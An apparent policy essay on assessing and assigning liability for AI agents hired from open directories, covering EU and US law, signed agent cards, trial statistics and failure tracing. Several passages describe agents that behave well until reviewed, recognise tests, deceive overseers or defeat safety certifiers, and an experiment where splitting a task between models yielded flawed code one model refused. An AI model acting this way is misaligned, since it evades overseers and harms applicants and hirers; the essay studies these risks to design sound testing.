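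Suppose instead that a consumer asks an assistant to book a weekend in Lisbon, and the assistant hires a booking agent from an open directory. Booking travel is not a high-risk use, so Articles 9, 15, 25(4), 26 and 72 do not apply. The consumer is not a deployer either, because the trip is personal. An employer that used the same assistant for business trips would be a deployer, but would not have the duties that apply to high-risk systems.

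Some transparency rules in Article 50 remain and have applied since 2 August 2026. The assistant must make clear to the consumer that it is an AI system, unless this is obvious. The booking agent deals only with the assistant, so it has no person to inform. Article 50 does not require anyone to tell the consumer that a second agent chose the hotel.

The Act's bans also still apply, including its ban on manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, but an agent that books a disappointing hotel is unlikely to breach them. Schnurr points out that EU market surveillance rules also cover AI systems outside the high-risk list. A provider must inform the authorities if it has reason to believe that its system threatens health, safety or fundamental rights. This duty might apply to a booking agent that leaked passport numbers, but probably not to one that always picked the hotel paying the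 highest commission. Consumer and data protection law may help, as may the rules on product security, online marketplaces and product liability, but the AI Act itself does not require anyone to check how well the agent books hotels.

This could change if the consumer also wants a guide for the day and the remote agent ranks self-employed guides. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission classifies as high-risk a similar tool that an online platform uses to rank self-employed people for consumers. Such a ranking can affect their livelihoods. From December 2027, the remote agent might therefore be a high-risk system, and the assistant might be part of one, even though both companies only meant to sell holidays. The assistant's developer would have to program it to recognize when it is choosing a person rather than a hotel.

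## What an assessment made before hiring can establish

For recruitment, the EU AI Act calls for accuracy figures, which somebody has to get by testing real agents. Staffing firms and directory operators can do this testing only if they can learn enough about the agents from outside. Otherwise, the remote provider must do it, or the software company must limit which agents its assistant may hire. How much an outsider can learn depends on the question, and the easiest one to answer is who runs the agent.

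### What a signature on an agent card proves

To sign a card, the remote provider puts the contents into a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no unnecessary spaces, so that any two programs reading the card get the same text. It then computes a signature from that text with a secret private key. The hiring system fetches the matching public key, prepares the text in the same way and checks the signature. The check fails if anyone has changed even one character since signing.

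The value of the check depends on where the public key comes from. The A2A Protocol specification allows the signature to include a web address for the key, or the hiring system to use a store of keys it already trusts. Suppose an impostor copies the screening agent's card, replaces the address where work is sent with its own, signs the altered card with its own key and publishes that key on its own website. An assistant that fetches the key from that website will find the signature valid, so it also has to check that the key belongs to the company named on the card. An impostor whose domain differs from the real one by a hyphen might still pass that check, so it would help if directory operators recorded each company's genuine domain.

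A valid signature on a card, checked against the right key, shows which domain issued the card and that nobody has altered it since. Microsoft (2026) describes signed cards as a means of "cryptographic identity verification". Ghumare's more cautious description is more useful to a hirer: a signature protects the card from tampering but "does not fix identity", because the hirer must still decide whether to trust the organisation behind the key. A remote provider can sign a false claim as easily as a true one, and it can replace the model behind the address without changing the card or its signature.

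Many agents do not offer even this much. The OpenID Foundation, a non-profit that maintains widely used login standards, told the US standards institute in its *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) that companies usually distribute information about agents and MCP servers informally and unsigned. Security teams often cannot tell if a remote agent is legitimate, so they keep lists of approved agents by hand.

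The submission also describes weak revocation, meaning companies struggle to cancel a permission before it expires. Its contributors had seen a live system that stored four-month access tokens for agents. Suppose the staffing firm gives the screening agent such a token to read its applicant database, and discovers a week later that the agent is leaking CVs. Unless the firm can cancel the token, the agent can keep reading the database for more than three months. The OpenID Foundation recommends that most tokens expire within minutes and that companies be able to cancel them at once. A2A's specification forbids hirers to rely on revoked keys, but its signing rules do not explain how a hirer would learn that a remote provider had revoked one.

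The OpenID Foundation proposes that bodies trusted by many companies sign the details of agents and issue "trust marks" to those that have passed a security review. A hiring system would check the mark automatically and refuse the agent if the check failed. The foundation maintains a standard for doing this, so it has an interest in the idea. As evidence that such schemes work for very large numbers of devices, it cites Secure Boot, in which a computer checks the signature on its start-up software before running it. But Secure Boot checks the software itself, while the hirer of a remote agent can check only a document about the agent.

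It is also unclear what a trust mark would identify. The OpenID Foundation considers it unresolved whether an agent keeps its identity after an update. It adds that two agents built on the same model can behave in fundamentally different ways if their instructions differ, and that existing identity systems cannot represent the difference. A mark issued to the screening agent in March might therefore still be valid in June, even if the agent is by then following new instructions that nobody has reviewed.

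The internet draft *A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications* (King, Ramdhany and Liu, 2026; expires 16 September 2026) recommends treating the addresses and capabilities of newly found agents as untrusted until the hirer has verified them through authentication and authorisation. Those checks can confirm who runs the screening agent and what it may access, but someone has to give the agent work to find out how well it ranks warehouse supervisors.

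### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose a directory operator sends the screening agent 300 jobs made up of invented applications. The operator checks for one unmistakable fault, a ranking that includes someone who did not apply, and never finds it. The operator cannot conclude that the agent never makes this mistake, because an agent that makes it occasionally might, by chance, not make it in these 300 jobs.

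It can work out how lucky. If the agent fails on a share p of jobs, and each job is independent of the others, the chance of 300 jobs without a failure is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

An agent with a failure rate above about 1% would have had less than a 5% chance of passing. A clean result is still compatible with a rate of about 1%, or about ten failures in 1,000 hires. The real number could be lower, or even zero, but the test does not show this.

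For larger tests, dividing three by the number of trials gives almost the same answer.

| Trials, all without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Expected failures in 1,000 hires at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95 |
| 300 | 1% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.1 |

Ten failures in 1,000 hires may be tolerable if the recruiter can see and correct each mistake. They would be much worse if each one leaked a job's 400 applications, exposing 4,000 people in total. A few hundred trials can find common faults but can't rule out rare, serious ones.

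Bias is harder to measure, because no single ranking proves it. If the tester sends pairs of CVs that differ only in age, a fair agent should prefer the younger applicant about half the time. With 300 pairs, the margin of error is about 5.7 percentage points, so the test could easily miss an agent that prefers the younger applicant 55% of the time. With 5,000 pairs, the margin falls to about 1.4 points.

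All these figures assume independent trials, which can be hard to arrange. If the operator writes ten CVs and makes 30 slightly different copies of each, the agent may treat all 30 copies of a CV alike. In the worst case, the operator has run only ten separate trials, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 26%. Trials may also not be independent if the agent remembers earlier jobs, since its 300th answer may depend on the first 299. The OpenID Foundation warns that some AI products keep memories from one session to the next, whatever the context.

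A remote provider could also abuse a test by retaking it until its agent passes. An agent that fails on 1% of jobs has about a 5% chance of completing 300 without a failure. If the provider can take the test 20 times, with new jobs each time, it has about a 63% chance of passing at least once. A hirer who sees only the successful result would be badly misled, so the tester should also publish the number of attempts.

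### When the figure no longer applies

The calculation estimates how often one version of an agent fails on one mix of jobs. The estimate no longer holds when the version or the mix changes, and the hirer may not notice the change.

The agent can change even when the remote provider edits nothing. Model developers commonly offer access to fixed versions of a model and also through a general name that always refers to the latest version. If the screening agent uses the general name, its model may change overnight. A fixed version avoids this until the developer retires it. Suppose the agent failed on 0.5% of jobs when the operator tested it and fails on 5% after such a change. About 50 of the next 1,000 hires will then end in failure, although the published bound is still 1%.

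Sometimes the change is deliberate. The OpenID Foundation describes a demonstration in which a tool offering a random fact of the day seemed harmless at first but later began stealing data. A dishonest remote provider could likewise make its agent behave well until the agent had passed the directory's review and collected good ratings. More trials before hiring would not reveal the problem, because the agent would behave well in all of them.

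The jobs can change even if the agent does not. Imagine that the screening agent never fails on English applications but fails on 15% of Polish ones, and that the operator tested it only in English. If a fifth of a staffing firm's jobs are in Polish, the agent will fail on 3% of the firm's jobs overall. The operator's test results would be accurate for the English jobs but would not show the failures on Polish ones. A firm with good records could estimate its overall failure rate by weighting the rate for each kind of job by how often that kind comes up. It would need test results for each kind, and someone would have to run trials to get most of them.

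An agent might also behave differently when somebody is testing it. In 2015, US regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. A remote provider could do something similar if the test jobs were easy to spot, for example because they all came from the directory operator's account or used obviously invented names. An agent might also do this without the provider intending it. The OpenID Foundation mentions research in which models strategically deceived the people or systems overseeing them.

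A tester can check whether the agent behaves differently when it is being tested by sending it the same applications twice, once from an account known to be a tester's and once from one that looks like an ordinary customer's. A consistent difference between the two sets of rankings would be strong evidence of cheating. If there is no difference, the agent may be honest or may have recognised both as tests. The most realistic test material is real applications from old vacancies, but the staffing firm would need a lawful basis for sending them to a company it has not yet decided to trust.

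### Whether anyone could prove an agent safe

Trials can't show that an agent never fails, so a hirer might prefer proof that it is safe. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) argues that no general method for proving this can exist. The paper models an agent as a language model that sends programs to a computer to run, reads the results and decides what to run next. It defines an agent as unsafe if the agent ever sends a program that does something dangerous.

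An agent might first run a harmless program and then, if that program finishes, run a dangerous one. To predict whether the agent is safe, a tester has to know whether the first program will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine this for every program. So no method can correctly predict the safety of every agent, even if the tester has the agent's complete description.

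Franco and Gershenson also show how to defeat any particular predictor. Suppose a certifier has software that examines an agent and always gives a verdict. Someone could build an agent that runs this software on itself and then runs the dangerous program only if the verdict is "safe", so the certifier would always be wrong about that agent.

Real computers have limited memory and time, so the question is answerable in principle. But the problem is then PSPACE-complete, and every known method for solving such problems can take impractically long as they grow.

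These results concern guarantees that cover all agents, including ones built to defeat the test, so it is still possible to estimate how often an ordinary screening agent fails. The difficulty also comes from letting the language model run arbitrary programs, so an agent that could only read applications and return a ranking would be easier to analyse. The remote provider could build such an agent, but a hirer could not confirm from outside that the provider had done so. A hirer should be suspicious of any certificate of complete safety for a general-purpose remote agent, but an evaluator could honestly certify a failure rate for a stated version and stated kinds of job.

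### Agents that pass alone and fail together

Even a perfect test of the screening agent would not show how it works with the recruiting assistant. The older experiment by Jones and colleagues, which Nugteren cites, shows how two models can together produce harmful work that neither would produce alone. The researchers used 100 programming tasks with three possible security flaws each, for a total of 300 cases. In each case, the goal was a working program that contained the chosen flaw.

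A stronger model, Claude 3 Opus, refused to write such programs. A weaker one, Llama 2 70B, was willing but usually not capable enough, succeeding in 2% of cases. The researchers then split the task between the two models, asking Claude for a secure program without mentioning the flaw and asking Llama to edit the flaw in. This produced the 43% success rate that Nugteren cites. Splitting the task was not enough by itself, because Llama succeeded in only 3.3% of cases when it did both steps.

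Claude wrote secure programs in this experiment, so a safety test of Claude alone would rightly have passed it. But this pair showed the largest gain of the 15 the researchers tried, and the other results varied widely. Mistral 7B succeeded in 24.3% of cases by itself and 49.7% with Claude 3 Opus. Mixtral 8x7B did slightly worse with the smallest Claude model than alone. GPT-4 judged all the programs, so the exact percentages also depend on its accuracy.

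In this part of the experiment, a person worked out how to divide the task. Jones and colleagues also tried a method in which the weaker model generated harmless related tasks, had the stronger model solve them, and used the solutions to complete the original task. This is closer to hiring, because one AI system chooses the tasks it gives another.

More recent work suggests that combinations can also go wrong by accident. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tested 16 models on tasks containing four kinds of hazard, including hidden instructions. All four hazards together reduced the share of tasks completed by 38.2 percentage points, less than the 67.3-point sum of their separate effects, probably because different hazards often spoiled the same tasks. A tester who checked each hazard separately and added up the results would have overestimated the total damage,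 but would also have missed 18.9% of the kinds of failure that appeared with all four hazards.

Those hazards came from the agents' surroundings, not from other agents. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) found that working in teams increased agents' violations of safety limits. More than half of the agents committed violations, whichever software ran the team, and many violations involved information that one agent passed to another. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) investigated how an attacker could produce malicious behaviour from installed skills that are each harmless. None of these experiments tested a system that hired a stranger's agent over the internet. Agents from different companies might do worse because nobody designed them to work together, or better if each treats the others' messages with suspicion.

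Franco and Gershenson prove that agents which are provably safe alone can be unsafe as a group. A hirer therefore cannot conclude that a combination of agents is safe because each one has its own certificate. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which analyses AI agents that work across organisations, recommends assembling all the agents as their users will deploy them and letting them interact over many rounds in a controlled environment. Some failures take time to develop, so a single question and answer would not reveal them.

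This advice is hard to follow for a remote agent because the tester cannot copy the agent into its own laboratory, so the remote provider would have to offer a test version that matched the one doing real work. There are also too many combinations to test. With 50 recruiting assistants and 200 screening agents, there are 10,000 pairs, and running 300 trials for each would take 3 million trials. Whenever one screening agent changed, testers would have to repeat its tests with all 50 assistants.

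Software engineers have long had a similar problem with features that work separately but clash when combined. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) points to combinatorial testing, which looks for faults that only particular combinations of settings trigger. Suppose the recruiting assistant has ten on/off settings, such as whether it shortens CVs or removes names. There are 1,024 combinations, but six well-chosen tests can cover every on/off combination of any two settings. If shortening CVs causes trouble only when the assistant also translates them, at least one of the six tests will have both turned on. The software company would have to repeat each test many times, because language models can give different answers to the same request. It also controls only its own settings, so it could still miss a clash with the screening agent's instructions.

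### Tracing a failure afterwards

If testing beforehand cannot catch everything, the parties could perhaps hire first and assign fault after a failure, but only if they can trace its cause. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested how well AI systems trace failures to their source. They collected 184 failures from 127 systems in which several agents worked together on questions with known answers, and had three experts identify the agent and step responsible.

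The researchers called an agent's action a decisive error if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. When there were several decisive errors, they treated the earliest as the step responsible for the failure.

They then tested language models on the records in three ways. The model was given the whole record at once, taken through it step by step until it identified a mistake, or asked repeatedly which half contained the error. Even the best method found the right agent only about half the time, and seldom the right step. On the one system that people had designed by hand, no method found the right step in more than 8.77% of cases. The three experts together spent about 84 hours on the work, or roughly 27 minutes per failure.

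These figures may understate what current AI systems can do. The reasoning models tested, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, are now old, and researchers have proposed new methods such as RAFFLES, cited in *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026). But a better model would still need complete logs, which the staffing firm would not have. The OpenID Foundation gives an example of a longer chain, in which a request passes from a person through several agents and the last service receives only the final agent's name.

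A court or contract might also assign responsibility differently from a rule that blames the earliest error. Suppose the recruiting assistant cuts the dates from a CV, and the screening agent treats the missing dates as unemployment. The bad ranking would have been prevented if the dates had been restored or the screening agent had asked about them. Under the researchers' rule, the assistant is responsible because its action came first. Under a rule that blames whoever could have prevented the harm most easily, the remote provider might be responsible instead. Even with complete records and a perfect investigator, the companies would have to agree in advance on a rule for assigning responsibility.

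Tracing also begins only after somebody notices a failure. Zhang and colleagues had the right answers, so they knew that each of their 184 tasks had failed. A recruiter who receives ten plausible names has no answers to check them against, and may never ask for an investigation.

### One-off checks and continuous monitoring

A single check before hiring is therefore most useful for facts that change slowly and that outsiders can see. The table shows how much an outsider could learn without the remote provider's help.

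| Assessment | What it can establish | What an outsider needs from the remote provider |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a signature | Which domain issued the card, if the key is genuine | A signed card |
| Sending test jobs | An upper limit on how often one version makes a visible mistake on those jobs | Access at a reasonable price, and notice of changes |
| Testing the pair | Faults in the combinations and settings tried | A test version that matches the live one |
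| Sending hidden test jobs after the hire | Whether visible mistakes have become more common | Nothing, if ordinary accounts are enough |
| Investigating a failure | Sometimes, which agent caused it | Complete logs |

Monitoring can show that an assessment result has gone out of date. Suppose the directory operator sends the screening agent ten hidden test jobs a day, and a new version raises its failure rate from 0.5% to 5%. The operator will see the first failure after two days on average, and has a 95% chance of seeing one within six days. A single failure would not prove that anything had changed, since the old version had a 26% chance of failing at least once in the 60 jobs sent over six days. The operator would need to run many more trials quickly to find out.

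In the meantime, the agent is doing real work. If it handles 100 jobs a day, it will have failed on about ten by the end of the second day and 30 by the end of the sixth. The hirers could limit these failures by giving a new version only a few jobs at first, although a dishonest remote provider might behave well on small jobs and wait for a large one. A remote provider could help by promising to keep a version unchanged for 90 days, or to let hirers stay on the old version while they test the new one. The result of the first assessment would then hold for as long as the provider kept its promise, at least for similar jobs.

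The OpenID Foundation recommends treating agents as "continuously evaluated" workloads, but its submission also describes gaps in current monitoring. Some security tools inspect ordinary web traffic and stop tracking an MCP connection when it switches to a different protocol for continuous messages. Better tools could fix this, but they still wouldn't show what the remote provider does on its own servers, or whether the applicants it rejected would have made better supervisors.

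How much to assess before hiring, rather than monitor afterwards, depends largely on whether a mistake can be undone. If a remote agent translates a job advertisement badly, the staffing firm can notice, correct the advertisement and hire a different agent next time, so a quick identity check followed by monitoring may be enough. But if the firm sends 400 applications to a dishonest provider, it cannot get them back. Before the first hire for such a task, the firm or the software company needs evidence of how the provider handles data, and an outsider cannot get most of that evidence by sending test jobs.

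## Who can assess at least cost, and who has reason to do it

Each party can check some things about a remote agent more cheaply than the others can. Legal scholars and judges have developed two tests for turning such differences into duties. They use one to choose which party should bear a cost and the other to determine how much care a given party owes.

### Two tests from accident law

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. The law should therefore make the "cheapest cost avoider" pay, the party that could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost. That party will then take the precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent, without a court having to identify them. In a 1972 article, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff asked instead who is best placed to compare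 the two costs and act on the answer. A staffing firm that cannot see which agents its assistant considers would fail this test, even if checking an agent cost it very little.

Companies can correct a poor allocation by contract if they have time to bargain, but nobody bargains during a hire that takes seconds. When it is unclear who can avoid a loss most cheaply, Calabresi suggested charging the party that can most easily pay others to take precautions. This suggests charging the software company, which already has contracts with its customers and could negotiate with a few dozen remote providers on behalf of all those customers.

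The other test comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was ashore, and it later sank. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board. Hand reasoned that an owner must take a precaution if

B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. If a precaution would prevent only part of the harm, its burden should be compared with that part.

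Suppose an untested screening agent has a 10% chance of being biased against older applicants, and a biased ranking for one vacancy costs the people it wrongly rejects $3,000 in total. For a staffing firm with one vacancy, the expected harm is 0.10 × $3,000 = $300, so the firm has no duty to run a $20,000 bias test. If the remote provider ranks applicants for 3,000 vacancies a year, the expected harm is 3,000 × $300 = $900,000. The provider then has a duty to run the test even if it would prevent only 3% of that harm, or $27,000. The firm still has a duty to take inexpensive precautions. For example, it should look for published bias results if a half-hour search costs $30 and would prevent half of the $300 expected harm.

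Applying the Hand rule to one firm at a time can excuse a lot of harm. If each hire carries $300 of expected harm and testing the agent costs more than that, the rule doesn't require any single firm to test, even though the expected harm across 200,000 such hires would be $60 million.

Real courts rarely have numbers like these. Nobody knows how likely an agent is to be biased until someone tests it, and it is hard to put a price on losing a job. Discrimination law also does not usually excuse an employer for skipping a test because it was expensive. The rule is more useful for comparing the parties than for calculating exactly what each one owes.

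### Counting the assessments

Suppose 10,000 staffing firms each hire 20 agents a year from a directory that lists 500. If every firm assesses every agent it hires, that makes 200,000 assessments. If 50 software companies each assess all 500 agents, that makes 25,000. If the directory operator or the remote providers assess each agent once, 500 assessments are enough.

Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act would also have someone vet sellers once for everybody. According to CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents*, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could create a registry certifying the privacy and cybersecurity protections of companies that sell AI agent software. DLA Piper's *Senator Warner’s discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026) reports that Warner released the draft for comment on 29 June 2026 without formally introducing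 it.

But an assessment goes out of date, and part of it differs from one hirer to the next. If each agent has 12 versions a year and every version needs a new assessment, the 500 assessments become 6,000 and the 200,000 become 2.4 million. The remote provider can reassess an updated agent with less work, because it can repeat only the tests that the change affects, while an outsider may have to repeat them all.

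For the part that depends on use, such as recognising Polish forklift licences, there are still 200,000 pairs of firm and agent to consider.

The prices in the table are invented. The common part of an assessment, which has the same answer for every hirer, costs $20,000. Remote providers pay $2,000 to repeat it for each later version, while everyone else pays the full price again. The part that depends on how a firm uses the agent costs that firm $200 per agent, because it can test with its own past vacancies. Anyone else pays $1,000, because they must first obtain the records and learn about the job. Each firm's use needs one check a year.

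| Who does the work | Common part, one version | Common part, 12 versions | Part that depends on use | Total for the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staffing firms | $4 billion | $48 billion | $40 million | $48.04 billion |
| Software companies | $500 million | $6 billion | $200 million | $6.2 billion |
| Directory operator | $10 million | $120 million | $200 million | $320 million |
| Remote providers | $10 million | $21 million | $200 million | $221 million |
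| Remote providers for the common part, firms for their own use | $10 million | $21 million | $40 million | $61 million |

Assessing a single version costs the same whether the directory operator or the remote providers do it. With updates, assessment by the remote providers is much cheaper. The staffing firms can assess the part that depends on use at the lowest cost, but they are by far the most expensive assessors of everything else. Splitting the work costs $61 million, about two thirds of which goes to the firms' own checking.

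The firms' advantage depends on how different their vacancies are. If their uses fall into 20 kinds, such as warehouse jobs in Polish or nursing jobs in English, the remote providers could test all 500 agents on all 20 kinds for 500 × 20 × $1,000 = $10 million, a quarter of what the firms would spend. With more than 80 kinds, testing by the firms would cost less again.

The directory's size also matters. If it listed a million agents and hirers used only 500, testing every agent before listing would cost $20 billion, nearly all of it wasted. Requiring the test before an agent's first sensitive job would make more sense.

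The table also doesn't account for whether sellers' results can be trusted. Sellers have reason to overstate them, so some of the money saved should go towards checking. The directory operator could repeat the common part for a random tenth of the agents each year. This would add $1 million a year (50 × $20,000), which is small compared with the rest.

### Who loses money when a hire goes wrong

The party that can assess an agent at the lowest cost may have no reason to do so. Zhang and Xu reach this conclusion in their economic model of agents that use people's accounts. When users can delegate freely, some of the harm an agent causes falls on others, so its provider receives only part of the benefit of making it safer and spends too little on safety.

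When a hired screening agent rejects older job applicants, those applicants bear most of the loss. The remote provider still collects its fee, the directory operator still collects its commission, and the software company keeps its subscriber. The staffing firm might lose a client if the supervisors it places perform badly, but the client won't complain about better candidates it never met. Liability could shift some of the applicants' loss to one of the companies.

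### The EU's new product liability rules

The revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even without proof that they were careless. EU countries must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date. Software counts as a product, even when people use it over the internet, so the remote provider would be the manufacturer of the screening agent.

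The directive would do little for the 400 applicants, however. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data that people do not use solely for work. Under its recitals, discrimination, a privacy breach or a purely financial loss is not enough by itself for a claim.

Under the directive, a warehouse visitor injured by a forklift that a remote agent was directing could claim from the remote provider. The developer of the warehouse's AI system might also be liable, because a manufacturer is liable for a defective component that makes its product defective if the component was within the manufacturer's control. A digital service can be a component if the product could not perform one of its functions without it.

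It is uncertain whether a newly hired agent is within the developer's control. Under a recital, a manufacturer does not consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible or by not prohibiting it. So if an owner connects an ordinary program to an outside service, the program's developer would not usually become liable for that service. But a system that searches a directory and connects to an agent by itself does so because its developer built it that way. This seems closer to consent, though no court has yet decided the point.

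If both companies are liable, the visitor can recover the full amount from either, and the companies must then settle their shares between themselves. The developer therefore has a reason to choose remote providers that can pay. Neither company can exclude its liability to the visitor by contract.

The warehouse that uses the system is not liable under the directive unless it substantially modifies the product, although it may be liable under other laws. An online platform where consumers buy from traders can be liable if it presents a product as its own or as under its control, and fails to name a responsible company in the EU within a month of being asked. A directory could usually avoid this liability by showing clearly who sells each agent.

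The rules on evidence may give companies the strongest reason to test. Once an injured person has presented a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. A company with good test records would be in a much stronger position than one that had tested nothing.

### American bills on AI agents

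US law gives injured people some ways to sue. Aaron Rieke, a former FTC official quoted by Keith (2026) in *Panel*, said that a negligence claim generally requires a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, a legally recognised injury, and a causal link between the failure and the injury. The applicants may have a better chance with an age discrimination claim. According to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a federal court in *Mobley v. Workday* let a job applicant proceed on the theory that a company selling AI hiring tools can be liable for discrimination as the employer's agent. If that theory succeeds, applicants might be able to sue the company behind a remote screening agent as well as the employer.

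On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. MeriTalk reports that the bill would apply parts of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, to operators that knowingly run an AI agent that recklessly causes damage or loss. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they did not build in reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, that their agent could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop violations.

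Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported that the bill had been introduced, but it had not passed when Dickinson Wright wrote about it on 9 November. Its prospects are uncertain. According to Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, a Senate hearing the day before the announcement ended without agreement on next steps, and the White House prefers voluntary commitments.

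Suppose the recruiting assistant hires an agent to check work histories, and the agent breaks into a former employer's database. The company that runs the agent on its servers is the most natural "operator", because it sets the agent's permissions and can shut it down. A prosecutor might argue that the staffing firm also operated the agent by giving it a task through the assistant. The firm would reply that it had never heard of the agent, so it did not knowingly operate it. A rule that depends on what the firm knew could therefore reward firms that avoid finding out which agents their assistants hire.

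A different Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, would cover the staffing firm more easily. The text on Congress.wiki defines a deployer as someone who "uses or operates" an AI system, and a firm can use an agent that another company operates. The bill would class AI systems as products so that people could bring product liability claims over them, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Josh Hawley's office.

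The Hawley–Murphy bill could also give the software company a reason to test its assistant. If the assistant cannot hack but can hire an agent that does, a court would have to decide whether the assistant has a hacking capability. A cautious developer would assume that it does and test the assistant with a private directory, as described earlier.

The bill would not help the applicants, because ranking people unfairly is not hacking. It may also change the law on hacking less than it seems to, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act already has a recklessness standard, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) points out. However, that standard applies only to someone who intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, which is hard to prove against a company whose software did so unexpectedly.

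Representative Lori Trahan has proposed another bill, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). This matters most to third parties because they have no contract with any of the companies.

### What business customers agree to

While legislators consider making AI companies pay, some of those companies are using contracts to move the cost to their customers. Dickinson Wright quotes a large provider's updated commercial terms, which make the business customer "solely responsible" if the provider's AI makes a mistake. The firm does not name the provider, but National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms* describes terms from Meta, in force since 30 October 2026, that make customers entirely responsible for AI errors. Businesses could not negotiate these terms, and Meta told those that disagreed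 to stop using its products for business.

An archived version of OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) had similar provisions. It made customers responsible for all activity under their accounts, and it also covered other companies' products offered through OpenAI's services, which customers could choose to use at their "sole discretion". That wording assumes a person made the choice. If an assistant with such terms hired the screening agent by itself, the staffing firm could argue that it never chose the agent, and the software company would reply that the firm chose to let the assistant hire.

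On 18 November 2026, OpenAI revised its terms for ChatGPT's Business Hub. Digiday's *OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT Business Hub terms after legal language raises concerns* reports that each business now gives up certain claims arising from its own chatbot, called a "Business Agent", including claims about how OpenAI uses customer data with it.

A supplier can reasonably refuse responsibility for uses it cannot see. If a staffing firm gives a general assistant the wrong job description, the software company should not have to pay. But a contract term that disclaims responsibility for every error makes customers do the part of the assessment that is common to all of them, which costs the most when they do it. The term also gives the software company less reason to choose agents well.

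Terms like Meta's and OpenAI's bind only the companies that accept them, so a rejected applicant can still sue whichever company the law makes liable. The terms then affect which company finally pays.

### When one agent appoints another

People have long hired agents who then hire others, and the law of agency has rules for this. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) explains the basic ones. An agent acts for a principal within the authority the principal gives, which includes implied authority to do what the agent reasonably understands the task to require. If you ask an agent to send a document overnight without naming a courier, the agent may choose one. An agent who spends $150 after you set a limit of $100 has exceeded their authority and may owe you the extra $50.

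The screening agent reads 400 applications and makes the judgement that the recruiter asked the assistant to make, so choosing it involves more than choosing a courier to carry a sealed envelope. A human assistant who passed this work to a stranger without asking would probably have exceeded their authority.

Riedl and Desai concentrate on the relationship between a principal, an agent and the other party to a deal. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's summary of agency law, an agent may appoint a subagent only with authority to do so, and is then responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. A human recruiter who properly delegated the ranking would therefore answer to the staffing firm for the result.

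An AI assistant cannot be held responsible for anything. Dickinson Wright notes that the *Restatement* treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, not as an agent. To outsiders, the staffing firm is therefore the obvious party to hold responsible, since its tool made the hire. The firm might argue that the software company is more like the human recruiter, because it sells a service that selects subcontractors on the firm's behalf, and so would be responsible to the firm for the remote provider's work. This argument is sensible, but it rests only on an analogy, and the software company's terms will probably exclude such responsibility.

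The remote provider can usually insist on payment. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, a contract made by software can bind a business even if no person reviewed it. Agency law also protects outsiders who rely on signs of authority that a principal has allowed an agent to show. Riedl and Desai add that an outsider who loses money because a human agent exceeded their authority can normally sue that agent. An AI agent has no money, so the remote provider would have to recover the loss from the staffing firm or the software company.

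Agency law also requires loyalty. Riedl and Desai describe a shopping agent that finds an item for $425 but buys it for $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with the seller. The buyer, who set a limit of $500, may never notice. A recruiting assistant could prefer screening agents whose providers pay the software company a commission. The software company would then profit from a poor choice, so it should not be the only party that decides which agents are good enough.

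### Providers who cannot pay and harm that nobody notices

Liability gives the remote provider a reason to test only if someone can make it pay. Suppose a small provider has $10,000 in the bank and a 1% chance each year of leaking applications, which would cost the applicants $1 million. The expected harm is $10,000 a year, and a $2,000 security review would remove the risk. But the provider can lose no more than $10,000, so the review saves it only 1% of that, or $100 a year, and it will skip the review. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this problem in "The Judgment Proof Problem" (1986).

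A provider abroad may cause the same difficulty even if it is rich, because the applicants might have to sue in another country or find assets that a court can seize. Some agents may have no identifiable owner at all. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes a proposal from three researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center to classify AI systems by their risk and by whether anyone can be held accountable. Society might tolerate a harmless system without an owner, but a hiring system that handles personal data should refuse any remote agent whose owner it cannot identify.

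Making the software company liable when the remote provider cannot pay would give applicants someone to sue. It would also give the company a reason to hire only from solvent providers in countries with reliable courts, though good small providers would lose business.

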